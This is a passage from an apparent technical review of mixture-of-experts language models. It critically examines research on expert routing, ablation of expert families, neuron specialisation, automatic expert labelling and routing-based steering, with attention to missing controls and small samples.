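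In Qwen3, most of the gain came from the expert bonus. The bonus alone raised the average by 1.3 points, moving the budget between layers alone raised it by 0.4, and the two together raised it by 1.9. More computation can't explain the improvement, because the method also beat ordinary routing with 12 experts per token on TruthfulQA. The method also raised the TriviaQA score of TeleChat3, a model with 105 billion parameters, from 40.0% to 41.6%.

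Random routing did worse than standard routing in every model, so changing the experts doesn't always help. But random routing isn't a matched control, and it lowers performance so little that it probably keeps much of the normal route. A better control would shuffle the impact scores among the experts in each layer, so that the same bonuses go to different experts. If the shuffled scores brought no improvement, the measured impacts would clearly be responsible for the original improvement.

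Hu and colleagues also tried two methods designed for dense models. DoLa compares the predictions of earlier and later layers, and ITI shifts the hidden state in a direction associated with true statements. Neither changed any model's average by more than 0.4 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that these methods act too late to recover knowledge from experts that never ran. The methods may also have failed because their settings didn't suit these models. Testing them on a dense model of similar ability would help to separate these explanations.

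### Did the model know the answer?

Hu and colleagues' central interpretation is that the model "knows" a fact but fails to "recall" it, because the router doesn't select the expert that holds it. Their measurements don't establish this, mainly because of which tokens they use.

The impact score measures what the model loses on a token when it can't use an expert that the router selected for that token. It doesn't test for dormant experts, which would help on tokens where the router didn't select them. An expert that the router didn't select on any hard token has no impact score. Yoon and colleagues test unselected experts directly by sampling alternative routes, but not on factual questions.

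The sample is also very small, because a thousand tokens yield only 100 hard ones. In Qwen3, these produce 800 expert selections per layer, or about six per expert. Engmann and colleagues found that removing experts does most of its damage on a few tokens, so one unusual token could give an expert the highest impact in its layer. An expert that the router selects on 1% of hard tokens has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample, and rarely selected experts are the ones the theory is about. Comparing impact scores from two separate samples would show how noisy the scores are.

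High loss on a token is weak evidence that predicting it requires rare knowledge. A model may also give the next word a low probability because several words would fit equally well, because a new sentence could begin in many ways, or because the text contains a typo or an arbitrary number. Among only 100 hard tokens from general web text, few are likely to involve obscure facts, and hardly any of those will resemble the facts in a test question.

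As direct evidence of dormant experts, Hu and colleagues plot each expert's impact in layer 22 of Qwen3 against the probability the router gives it. Many experts have a high impact but a low probability, and layers 29 and 36 look similar. But correct routing could produce the same pattern. Suppose an expert handles chemical formulas. The router gives it a probability of 0.3 on the 1% of tokens that contain formulas and almost zero elsewhere, so its average probability is about 0.003, less than half the average for an expert in Qwen3. Removing it on those tokens does a lot of harm. If the plot shows average probabilities, this expert would appear in the region that Hu and colleagues label dormant, even though the router used it when it was needed. Giving it a bonus on every token would make the routing worse.

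Much of TruthfulQA also doesn't test rare knowledge. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes such knowledge as covering rare entities, specialist subjects, languages with little text online, and poorly documented history and culture. Hu and colleagues' worked examples from TruthfulQA include whether people use only 10% of their brains, whether breaking a mirror brings bad luck, and who carried out the September 11 attacks. The correct answers are widely known, but the questions are difficult because a false answer is also widespread. A model can score better by becoming more sceptical in general, without recalling anything new. TruthfulQA's usual scoring also counts a refusal to answer as truthful, and Hu and colleagues don't report how informative the written answers were.

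DeepSeek's results fit a change in how the model answers better than improved recall, since its written answers to TruthfulQA improved by 16.8 points while its TriviaQA score slipped. The best evidence for improved recall comes from GPT-OSS-20B, whose largest gain, 3.7 points, was on TriviaQA, which requires the model to produce facts. But the TriviaQA score depends on exactly matching the expected answer, so a change in phrasing could have contributed to the gain.

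A model can also fail to produce a rare fact for reasons unrelated to routing. Badhe and colleagues review several:

- The fact appeared so seldom in training that the model learned it weakly or not at all.
- The model stores more features than its hidden state has dimensions, so common patterns interfere with rare ones.
- Later training to be helpful and safe taught the model to hedge on obscure questions.
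- The software that picks each next word discards unlikely candidates, including the right one.

Raising an expert's score might partly compensate for some of these, so an improved answer doesn't show that the router caused the original error. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't supply facts missing from the training text.

A more direct test would start with facts that a model states correctly under one wording of the prompt but not another, since it must have stored those facts. The experimenter would find an expert whose removal makes the correct answer wrong, and check that the router does not select it under the other wording. They would then force that expert to be used under the other wording and see whether the answer becomes correct, with random experts at the same gate weight as the control. If only the chosen expert corrected the answer, "the model knew but did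 not recall" would be a fair description.

### Other ways of adjusting routes at test time

Several other methods improve accuracy by changing which experts run, without retraining the model. They mostly promote experts that the router had already ranked fairly high.

For each new question, *C3PO* adjusts the expert weights to lower the loss on the correct answers to the three most similar questions in a reference set. It changes only the last token's routing in the last five layers. This raised OLMoE's average score on six multiple-choice tests from 69.9% to 79.2%. The adjustments mostly moved experts a short way up the router's ranking, since 99.8% of the experts in the final top eight had been in the router's original top 20.

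That gain may depend on the tests and the reference set. In *Rewiring Experts on the Fly*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran *C3PO* on tests that require written answers, with 100 reference questions per test instead of the thousands used in the original. OLMoE's average rose by only 0.8 points, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite's fell from 50.9% to 48.1%.

Their own method needs no reference questions. It learns a bias for each expert by lowering the model's loss on the prompt and the text generated so far, and repeats this every 128 tokens. Unlike the bonus in Counterfactual Routing, these biases change with the question. The method raised DeepSeek's average to 53.6%, but the gain depended on the choice of layers. Adjusting randomly chosen layers lowered the average to 49.8%, below the unmodified model's.

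*Ban&Pick* promotes experts that the router already uses often. Its "Pick" part takes the experts that run most often on a subject and keeps the few whose removal changes the model's predictions most. When one of these experts just misses selection (ranks 9 to 16 in Qwen3), it replaces the lowest-scoring selected expert. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 80.7% to 85.3%, which is seven more correct answers in 150 attempts.

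Forcing the same experts in regardless of rank gave unstable results and lowered accuracy on two of three mathematics tests. The router's ranking suggests why. On common mathematical tokens, it selected one of the key mathematics experts 68% of the time and ranked it just outside the selection another 25% of the time. On common general tokens, it ranked the expert outside the top 16 in 97% of cases. The router evidently ranked this expert high where it was useful, and any errors were near misses. *Ban&Pick* examined only frequently used experts, though, so it doesn't rule out that the router misjudges rarely used ones more seriously.

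Chen and colleagues' Expert-Sample method keeps the router's strongest choices and draws the other experts at random, without identifying which ones are underrated. It raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points over 20 combinations of model and test when four models each answered a question 32 times and a weighted vote picked the final answer. That gain may come from more varied answers rather than from an expert that stores a particular missing fact.

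*Knowledge Injection Exists in MoE?* (2026) reduces factual errors in nearly the opposite way to Hu and colleagues. It divides the experts in the later layers into more and less reliable groups, according to how confident and consistent they are, then uses the difference between the two groups' predictions to correct the model's answer. This method beat every other method it was compared with on four sets of questions. It resembles Shi and colleagues' self-contrast. Its success suggests that a model can give more accurate answers by giving unreliable experts less weight, even without activating dormant ones.

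Hu and colleagues don't report how low the router had ranked the experts that their bonus brought in. If most were near the cut-off, Counterfactual Routing would work much like *Ban&Pick*. If many came from the bottom of the ranking and the gains disappeared without them, that would be much better evidence for dormant experts. The fixed bonus may also shift the model's general behaviour, since researchers use similar biases to change the style or topic of a model's output.

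## Removing groups of experts to test for separate abilities

Counterfactual Routing assumes that particular experts hold particular knowledge. A direct test is to remove all the experts associated with one ability and see whether the model loses that ability but keeps the others. The comparison is essential because removing enough experts harms every ability. Selectivity is the degree to which an ablation harms the target ability and spares the rest.

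### Six families of experts in Command A+

In June 2026, Salomone and colleagues published a test of this kind on Command A+. They pre-registered it, meaning that they fixed their hypotheses and pass marks before disabling any experts. The test had four steps:

1. They ran labelled text through the model and recorded how much each expert was used on each kind of text.
2. For Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning, they picked the 16 of 128 routed experts with the highest lift. Lift usually means an expert's use on one kind of text relative to its use overall.
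3. They masked one family at a time in every layer and measured how much the loss rose on the family's own text and on the others.
4. They repeated the masking with random sets of 16 experts, which gave a threshold for each kind of text.

Salomone and colleagues counted a family as a separate module if the rise in loss on its own text exceeded the random threshold and the largest side effect was at most a third of the intended effect. They also applied a stricter test that allows for sampling error, in which the upper end of the side effect's 95% confidence interval must be below a third of the lower end of the intended effect's interval.

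| Family | Rise in loss on its own text (95% interval) | Random threshold | Largest side effect | Side effect / intended effect | Pre-registered rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 (1.73–1.86) | 0.64 | 0.43, English | 0.24 | pass | pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 (1.23–1.36) | 0.58 | 0.43, Arabic | 0.33 | pass | fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 (0.59–0.67) | 0.42 | 0.37, English | 0.59 | fail | fail |
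| Mathematics | 0.37 (0.33–0.41) | 0.15 | 0.08, general | 0.22 | pass | fail |
| Code | 0.49 (0.39–0.61) | 0.08 | 0.17, mathematics | 0.35 | fail | fail |
| General reasoning | 0.10 (0.05–0.16) | 0.19 | not given | – | fail | fail |

Only the Arabic family passed both versions of the test. Removing it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic Wikipedia articles sixfold, while the largest side effect was a 0.43-nat rise in loss on English. Salomone and colleagues conclude that most of this model's apparent modularity disappears under careful measurement.

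The table supports a milder conclusion, since three families passed the pre-registered rule and only one passed the strict rule. Mathematics has a slightly lower ratio of side effect to intended effect than Arabic, but it fails the strict rule because its effects are smaller and the sample is too small to estimate them precisely. To pass, its side effect on general reasoning would have to be reliably below 0.11 nats, and the estimate of 0.08 is too uncertain to establish that. The test therefore did not confirm a mathematics module, but this is not evidence that there isn't one.

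The rule also counts side effects without comparing them with those of the random sets. Masking the Spanish family raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43 nats, but the random threshold for Arabic is 0.64, so masking 16 random experts could plausibly have done as much harm. The mathematics family's effect on general reasoning, 0.08, was also below its random threshold of 0.19. Arabic seems to be easy to damage in this model, which alone could explain why the Spanish family looks unselective. A fairer rule would subtract the average random effect from both terms before taking the ratio.

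Salomone and colleagues looked for side effects only among related abilities, comparing languages with other languages, and mathematics with code and general reasoning. So although Arabic passed their test, removing its experts could still have harmed the model's programming.

### How the verdicts changed with the measurement

Salomone and colleagues scored the same ablations in several ways, and three of the six verdicts depended on the choice.

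The Spanish family was clearly selective on FLORES-200, a collection of passages translated into many languages. On Wikipedia articles, its side effect on Arabic rose to the limit, and it passed the pre-registered rule by 0.002 nats. The Spanish and Arabic families share two experts, but nobody has tested whether those two cause the side effect.

The verdict for mathematics depended on whether the test measured loss or correct answers. Loss on worked solutions gave the favourable ratio in the table. When the model had to solve problems, masking the mathematics family lowered its accuracy by 16 percentage points on MATH-500 and by 11 on MMLU-Pro, the test of general reasoning, so the side effect was about two thirds as large as the intended effect. Salomone and colleagues suggest that the two abilities share reasoning machinery, which matters only when the test requires reasoning. This is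 plausible, but MMLU-Pro includes questions on mathematics and physics, so the two tests partly overlap. The samples are also small. With 25 MATH-500 problems and 80 MMLU-Pro questions, the two falls amount to four problems and nine questions, and losing five fewer MMLU-Pro questions would have reversed the verdict.

Code gave three different results:

| Measure | Effect on code | Effect on mathematics |
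|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass their tests (HumanEval, 60 problems) | none | not given |
| Loss on the text of the problems | +1.29 nats | +0.62 nats |
| Loss on the solutions | +0.49 nats | +0.17 nats |

The model solved as many programming problems without its code family as with it, although its predictions of code-related text became much worse. The test used sixty problems, which is too few to rule out a modest fall in accuracy. Still, a rise in loss on the wording of a problem is evidently a poor guide to whether the model can solve it.

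Numerical precision made much less difference. The main experiment used a version of Command A+ with its expert weights compressed to 4 bits, which might have blurred the differences between experts. Salomone and colleagues repeated the ablations on the uncompressed model, and the loss on Arabic rose by 1.81 nats instead of 1.80. Arabic was again the only family to pass the strict rule. Spanish had passed the pre-registered rule by 0.002 nats and now failed it by 0.015, as one might expect of a result so close to the threshold.

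### What the controls leave open

Salomone and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B as a positive control, to check that their test could detect modularity where it exists. Other researchers had reported separate language and task experts in that model. Salomone and colleagues measured the overlap between sets of heavily used experts with the Jaccard index, which is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In Qwen3, the overlap averaged 0.60 between two languages and 0.19 between a language and a task. In Command A+, the averages were 0.49 and 0.40, so its routing separates languages from other abilities much less clearly.

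But this control only compares recorded routes, without masking any experts. It shows that the recording step can detect separate groups, but not that the ablation and the one-third rule would detect a module in Qwen3. The sets it compares also seem to differ from the families that Salomone and colleagues ablated, because the Spanish and Arabic families have an overlap of only 0.07. A proper positive control would mask Qwen3's language and task experts under the same rules.

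Salomone and colleagues acknowledge that they also had no negative control. They could have shuffled the labels on the text used to choose the families. If families chosen from shuffled labels passed as often as the real ones, passing would be weak evidence of separate abilities.

The way the researchers formed the families may have hidden some modularity. They appear to have masked the same expert numbers in every layer, as in their test of widely shared experts. If so, each family combined experts that specialise in the target ability in some layers with unrelated experts in others. Choosing the 16 experts separately for each layer would still remove 512 of the 4,096 experts, but might harm the target ability more and other abilities less.

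### Language experts and task experts

The evidence for separate groups in Qwen3 comes from *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They compared how often each expert ran on general English text with how often it ran on other languages and on two tasks, mathematics and medicine. They called an expert specialised if its share of tokens rose above its share on English by more than a set threshold. With thresholds of 30 percentage points or more, no expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPT-OSS-20B, OLMoE or Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE specialised in both another language and a task.

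Bandarkar and colleagues call this very convincing evidence of modularity, but the result depends largely on the threshold. An average expert in Qwen3 runs on 6.25% of tokens, so a rise of 30 percentage points is extreme and few experts qualify. For one intervention, they selected 22 mathematics experts from the 3,584 in Qwen3's middle layers. If 100 experts in those layers specialised in other languages, two unrelated sets of these sizes would share no experts about half the time. There also seems to be some overlap under a looser definition, since Salomone and colleagues report a figure of 0.19 for the same model.

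Their interventions provide better evidence. Disabling experts never improved performance, but the harm depended on the layer. Disabling many language experts in the middle layers, or task experts in the early and late layers, did little damage. Disabling language experts in the early and late layers, or task experts in the middle layers, greatly reduced performance. This is consistent with the early and late layers converting between a particular language and a common internal form that the middle layers work on.

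Bandarkar and colleagues then raised the scores of the middle-layer task experts they had identified from English text, and tested the models in other languages. They either added half a standard deviation of the layer's scores to each expert's score or forced the experts to run. The table gives average accuracy outside English, in percent.

| Model | Mathematics experts raised | Mathematics | Medical experts raised | Medicine |
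|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22 | 76.4 → 78.0 | 23 | 68.2 → 69.1 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 12 | 57.5 → 58.9 | 2 | 57.8 → 58.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9 | 68.9 → 71.5 | 6 | 63.8 → 64.5 |

All six averages rose, so experts identified from English mathematics seem to help with mathematics in Bengali or Swahili. But the gains are small, and Bandarkar and colleagues tuned the threshold and strength for each model. Moving slightly outside the chosen layers turned the gains into losses. English mathematics scores fell slightly in all three models, which presumably already used these experts enough in English.

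Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, measured how much removing language experts harmed Qwen3-30B-A3B. They took the 15 experts that each language used most in each layer, and counted an expert as exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than 40% of the expert's use across ten languages. They then masked one language's exclusive experts in five early, five middle or five late layers, and gave the model school mathematics problems in that language. They also scored how consistently the model answered French problems in French.

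| Layers masked | Swahili accuracy | Spanish accuracy | French accuracy | French consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 92.8 | 86.4 | 88.0 |
| Early (0–4) | 6.8 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| Middle (22–26) | 48.0 | 92.8 | 86.4 | 88.4 |
| Late (43–47) | 20.4 | 91.2 | 88.0 | 3.6 |

The model misread the problems when it ran without the early Swahili experts. Without the late French experts, it solved the problems as well as before but almost never kept to French, a loss that a benchmark checking only the final number would not have detected.

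Spanish hardly changed, but the Spanish mask may have removed almost nothing, because widely used languages other than English and Chinese have very few exclusive experts by this definition. The result therefore doesn't show that Spanish is spread evenly over the model. A control that removes the same number of experts as each mask, chosen at random, would show how much of the difference between languages comes from mask size.

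Averaging across languages also hides a large side effect. Masking the early Bengali experts lowered Bengali accuracy by 31.2 points and the average for the seven other languages by only 2.7. But Swahili alone fell by 20.4 points, about two thirds of the drop in Bengali, so the Bengali experts would fail Salomone and colleagues' one-third rule. The early Swahili experts would pass it, since removing them lowered Swahili accuracy by 48 points and Bengali accuracy by 12. Bengali and Swahili are unrelated and use different scripts, but Qwen3 was trained on relatively little of either, so these experts may partly process less familiar text in general.

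### One expert, many unrelated features

All of these tests remove whole experts, which makes sense only if an expert's functions belong together. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that they usually don't. A layer has a few dozen or a few hundred experts, while text contains thousands of distinct topics and constructions, so each expert must handle many. They propose that an expert handles a collection of narrow topics with little in common, which they call superposed specialisation.

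They give two reasons why training might produce this. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Load balancing over only a few documents at a time also makes experts less likely to specialise in a broad subject.

To test the idea, they used sparse autoencoders to break the hidden states of GPT-OSS-20B and OLMoE into features. For each expert, they estimated which 20 features most affected whether the router selected it. A language model described each feature in words, and a clustering program sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert covered one coherent subject, its 20 features should fall into one group. If they were random, they should fall into about 16.6:

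$$50\left(1-\left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right)\approx 16.6$$

The averages were 11.3 groups in layer 20 of GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. One expert responded both to C preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices, and another to both medical conditions and electronic components.

A single group is too strict a standard for coherence, because with 50 groups a subject such as medicine could cover several. The procedure also assigns each feature to at most one expert. If two experts respond to Java code, only one keeps a given Java feature, which could make experts look more mixed than they are. However, the figure of 16.6 assumes equal group sizes. Unequal groups would lower it, so the experts may be closer to random than the comparison suggests. Shuffling the actual features among the experts would give a fairer baseline.

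The count also gives all 20 features equal weight, however often they occur. An expert that mostly processes one subject would therefore look as mixed as one that processes several equally often. This may help explain the contrast with the expert that Zhuo and colleagues found in Qwen3-30B-A3B, most of whose sampled features concerned Java. Qwen3 also has more experts per layer than GPT-OSS-20B or OLMoE, so each one can be more specialized. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) takes a middle position, describing experts as specialists in fine-grained tasks such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

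*RouterInterp* examines why the router selects an expert, but not what the expert then does. An expert might apply a similar operation to C directives and to lists of spices. But if the account is even partly right, a mask aimed at one ability will usually remove parts of several others, and a test will often not detect this. Suppose an expert serves 11 of 50 topics, and a test measures the target topic and three others chosen at random. There is about a 50% chance that the test includes none of the expert's ten other topics.

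Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde point out that an expert that runs often on Spanish helps process Spanish, but this may be only a small fraction of what it does.

### Specialised neurons inside mixed experts

If experts are mixed, the units inside them might still be specialised. In November 2026, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for specialised neurons in six models. They ranked each neuron by the total size of its contribution to the layer's output on a body of text:

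$$I=\lVert w\rVert\,\sqrt{\sum_t \bigl(g(t)\,a(t)\bigr)^2}$$

Here a(t) is the neuron's activation on token t, g(t) is its expert's gate weight (zero if the expert doesn't run), and w is the column of the down-projection that the activation multiplies.

They used nine groups of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each appeared once as free text and once as multiple-choice questions, and code appeared only as free text. For each group, they took the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer. The neurons selected using two separate samples from the same group overlapped by 58 to 74%, compared with 15 to 24% for samples from different groups. Random selection would give an overlap of about 6%.

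Part of that agreement arises because text on one subject is routed to the same experts, and therefore to the same pool of neurons. Zhou and colleagues calculated how much overlap would result if the actual number of neurons from each expert were kept but the neurons were picked at random. The measured overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so particular neurons inside an expert are tied to particular kinds of text.

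In Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 16% of the experts still held 83% of the neurons selected for only one group. Those experts received 40% of the routing on their own kind of text and 14% on the rest. A subject has preferred experts, but they also contain neurons for other subjects. This could explain why masking an expert family affects its target but also causes side effects.

Zhou and colleagues then zeroed the top 10% of neurons for each group. Without the top neurons for code, all six models scored zero on HumanEval, where they had solved 37 to 98% of the problems. Without the top neurons for mathematics, none scored above 1.1% on GSM8K. Zeroing a random 10% of neurons lowered scores by at most 16 points.

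This shows that the models need these neurons for the matching tests. But Zhou and colleagues tested each damaged model only on tasks from the matching subject, so they don't know whether the loss was selective. The sets include neurons that are important for every subject, and the ranking favours large outputs. In Qwen3, all nine sets almost certainly include the neurons that produce the super experts' enormous outputs, and removing those ruins any long answer. OLMoE also fell to zero, though it has no super experts, so super experts can't be the whole explanation. Running the programming tests on the models without mathematics neurons, and the mathematics tests on those without code neurons, would help show whether the loss was selective.

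The top neurons also depend on the form of the task. The sets for free text and multiple-choice questions on the same subject shared only 35% of their neurons, averaged over several set sizes. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the top neurons for Chinese free text lowered accuracy on CEval, a multiple-choice exam in Chinese, from 84% to 77%. Removing the top neurons for Chinese multiple-choice questions instead lowered it to 37%. Some of what looks like knowledge of Chinese may therefore be the ability to answer multiple-choice questions in Chinese.

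Removing Qwen1.5-MoE's top neurons for medical multiple-choice questions even raised its score on PubMedQA, a medical test whose answers are yes, no or maybe, from 14.6% to 46.4%. The gain came from a change in how the model answered, not from better medical knowledge. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, while the damaged one mostly answered "yes" or "no".

### Routing by similarity of hidden states

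Human categories may also be the wrong way to group experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the fact that a router only multiplies the hidden state by a matrix P. For two tokens with hidden states h₁ and h₂, the difference between their router scores is limited by

$$\lVert Ph_1-Ph_2\rVert\le\lVert P\rVert\,\lVert h_1-h_2\rVert$$

where ‖P‖ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. Tokens with similar hidden states must therefore get similar scores. The reverse doesn't hold, because two hidden states can differ in a direction that the router ignores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version that uses only the directions in which real hidden states vary most, and they confirmed the pattern on pairs of tokens in five models.

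They conclude that specialisation comes from how the model arranges its hidden states, and they see no reason to expect this arrangement to match human categories. In one test, they took 60 language models' solutions to 30 competition problems and ran them through three MoE models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together handled 80% of the routing. Solutions to the same problem by different language models shared about 60% of these experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same language model. A language model's writing style seems to affect the routing about as much as the problem does.

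This is evidence against experts for particular problems, but not against experts for mathematics, since every solution in the comparison was mathematical. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that general web text and mathematical text tend to have different hidden states and to use different experts. Routing by hidden state is also compatible with routing by subject, because the router receives only the hidden state, so any specialisation by subject has to come through it.

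Their pruning experiment bears more directly on removal tests. In each of GPT-OSS-20B's last two layers, they kept only the 12 of 32 experts that the model used most on a single handwritten paragraph. The loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four different topics, but substantially more on the answers that followed. They suggest that while the model is reading a prompt, the hidden states in these layers mostly reflect the standard opening of its answer, so unrelated prompts are routed to the same experts. Someone who tested removal only on prompts would have concluded that 20 experts per layer were nearly useless.

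### Needing an expert and storing an ability in it

A selective loss shows that, on the text tested, the model relies on something in the removed experts more for one ability than for the others measured, but not that those experts store the ability. For example, removing Qwen3's three super experts ruined its competition mathematics but hardly affected its direct answers to simple science questions. Those two results alone would easily pass the one-third rule, but the experts mainly supply an attention sink, which the model uses for every subject and depends on most for long answers.

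Removing two groups of experts and finding opposite effects rules out the possibility that one ability is simply more fragile than the other. Command A+ shows this pattern, even though Spanish formally failed the one-third threshold. Masking the Arabic family raised the loss by 1.80 nats on Arabic and by no more than 0.43 on Spanish, while masking the Spanish family raised it by 1.29 on Spanish and 0.43 on Arabic. If one language were simply easier to damage, both masks would have raised its loss more than the other's, so the two families must do at least partly different things.

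Removal also tests only whether the experts are necessary. Keeping them and deleting the rest tests whether they are sufficient. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) did this with a standard MoE model that has 127 routed experts and one shared expert per layer. For each subject in MMLU and MMLU-Pro, it kept the experts that the subject used most. Keeping a quarter of the experts lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about 15. The complete model scored only 42.4% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so a fall of 15 points removes most of its advantage over guessing.

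They also trained a second model, EMO, with the same design, except that the router had to pick experts for all the tokens in a document from a common pool, whose size varied from document to document. EMO lost about 1 point when only a quarter of its experts were kept, and about 3 points with an eighth. With all its experts, it scored about the same as the standard model on MMLU, though somewhat lower on tests that require written answers. The keep-only test can therefore detect separable groups when a model has them. The ablations on Command A+ lacked this kind of positive control. The standard model's poor result suggests that ordinary training doesn't gather everything needed for a subject into a small group of experts.

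A loss that isn't selective is just as hard to interpret. The ability may be spread over the whole model, or it may be concentrated in neurons that share experts with other abilities. The experimenter may also have chosen the wrong experts, or the experts that replace the masked ones may themselves harm performance.

The Arabic family is therefore necessary for predicting Arabic text well, but its role is unclear. It could hold Arabic vocabulary, help the model understand Arabic, or keep its output in Arabic. Researchers could help separate these possibilities by masking the family in a few layers at a time, then asking the model questions in English about an Arabic passage and in Arabic about an English one.

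## Raising chosen experts to see what they produce

Masking the Arabic experts in Command A+ showed that the model needs them, but it did not show what they contribute. The reverse test starts with a hypothesis about what an expert does. The experimenter then gives that expert more weight and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

### Labelling experts automatically

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee used Gemini 3 Flash Preview to write a label for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and three layers of Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B.

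1. They ran about 62,500 snippets of 32 tokens through each model. For each expert, they kept the 40 snippets in which its largest single contribution (gate weight times output length) was highest.
2. Gemini read 20 of these snippets, along with the tokens that the expert's output favoured most at its peaks, and wrote a one-sentence label.
3. Gemini then read ten of the remaining snippets mixed with ten from other experts in the layer, and marked the ones that fitted the label.

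They scored each label with F1, which combines precision P (the share of marked snippets that belonged to the expert) and recall R (the share of the expert's snippets that Gemini marked):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Most experts had an F1 score above 0.8, and Qwen3's often scored above 0.9. Marking all 20 snippets would score 0.67, so 0.8 is good but not close to perfect. Most failures came from labels that were too narrow. Gemini described one OLMoE expert as predicting verbs of achievement, when it ran before all sorts of verbs. Every snippet Gemini marked was correct, but it found only one in ten of those it should have marked, for an F1 of 0.18.

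The labels describe only the text an expert responds to most strongly. An average OLMoE expert runs on an eighth of all tokens, or about 250,000 of the two million in the sample, but its label is based on a few dozen snippets. An expert can therefore have a clear label and still do many unrelated things on other tokens, as the idea of superposed specialisation predicts.

An expert's output can also be much more specialised than its input. One OLMoE expert has a label about the rules of role-playing games, but the router mostly sends it common words such as "and" and "of". It promotes a narrow set of tokens, including "raid", "spell" and "dungeon". Herbst and colleagues measured specialisation on a scale from 0, for an expert that matches the layer's average, to 1, for one that shares nothing with it. With the vocabulary split into 5,000 groups, this expert scored 0.10 for the tokens it received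 and 0.42 for the tokens it promoted.

To check the labels, they chose ten random experts in each of three OLMoE layers, and Gemini wrote 20 test sentences per expert from the label alone. Each sentence has a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They then ranked the layer's experts by how much each one's output directly added to the target's score. The expert being tested usually ranked in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router skipped it 80% of the time.

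Both results should be compared with chance. OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts per token, so being in the top eight mostly means that the router selected the expert. An average expert is absent from 87.5% of tokens, so an absence rate of 80% doesn't show that an expert is unusually selective. The useful finding is that the router selected the labelled expert on most of that expert's own sentences, compared with one in eight by chance.

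The test by Herbst and colleagues shows that a label can predict where an expert runs and which words its output favours. They call this causal attribution, but they didn't raise or disable any expert, so the test doesn't show that the model's prediction depends on the expert.

### Steering towards a "temporal" expert

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, by Ternovtsii and Bilak, does include interventions. The models are small, with 76 to 84 million parameters, and learned only from Wikipedia text. Each of their eight layers has 1,024 tiny experts of the form

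$$E_i(h)=u_i\,\operatorname{SiLU}(w_i\cdot h)$$

The vector w_i determines what the expert responds to, SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function, and u_i is the expert's output direction. The expert can only add a multiple of u_i to the hidden state, whatever the text. Comparing u_i with the model's vocabulary therefore shows which words the expert promotes. For one expert, these include "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier". The top ten words fell into a single clear category for about 15% of the 8,192 experts and were moderately mixed for 65%.

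Ternovtsii and Bilak steered a model whose router represents each token and each expert as a vector in a 64-dimensional space and picks the experts whose vectors are closest in direction to the token's. They moved the token's vector towards that of a chosen expert. Steering towards a temporal expert raised the probability of time words on 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%. The median increase for a geographic expert was 56% over 39 prompts. Results for other categories ranged from 84% for small whole numbers to 3% for social words such as "family".

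An increase of 321% means the probability became 4.2 times as high, for example rising from 1% to 4.2%. It would take a rise of about 1.5 in the scores of all time words, relative to other words, to produce this. The increase isn't surprising, because the expert's only possible output points towards time words, so the result mainly confirms that Ternovtsii and Bilak read the output directions correctly. Moving a token's point also changes its similarity to every expert in the layer, so some of the effect may come from the temporal expert's neighbours. Steering towards random experts would have been a useful control.

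The suppression test did include random experts as a control. Blocking a single geographic expert lowered the probability of place words by 23% on relevant prompts, and blocking a temporal one lowered the probability of time words by 34%. Blocking one random expert had no effect, but at most about 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer run on a token, so a random expert would almost never have been running anyway.

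Blocking an expert for number words also changed nothing, although steering towards number words had raised their probability by 63%. The router rarely selected that expert on the test prompts. Steering can reveal an effect an expert can have, even on text where the model doesn't normally use that expert.

### Definite effects from arbitrary routing

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, a companion paper by Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), seems to contradict the idea that each expert has a particular role. ("Equifinality" means reaching the same end by different paths.) The researchers trained similar models with different routing methods, including two in which the router was not trained. One assigned tokens to experts using fixed random directions, and the other used a hash, a fixed rule based on the token's position.

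| Routing method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Learned, ordinary linear router | 32.76 |
| Learned, closest direction in 64 dimensions | 33.93 |
| No routing: a dense layer of 12 neurons | 34.49 |
| Fixed random directions | 35.03 |
| Hash of position | 36.04 |

Perplexity was 1.1 points worse with the fixed random router than with the learned router of the same kind, and 2.1 points worse with the hash router. It was 2.2 points worse with a learned router that ran only one expert per token. Each of these three results comes from a single training run.

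Experts can still have definite effects because they learn their roles from the tokens they receive. With C now the loss summed over tokens, the gradient for the weights θ_j of expert j is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial\theta_j}=\sum_{t:\,j\in S_t} g_j(t)\;\nabla_{y_t}C\cdot\frac{\partial E_j(x_t)}{\partial\theta_j}$$

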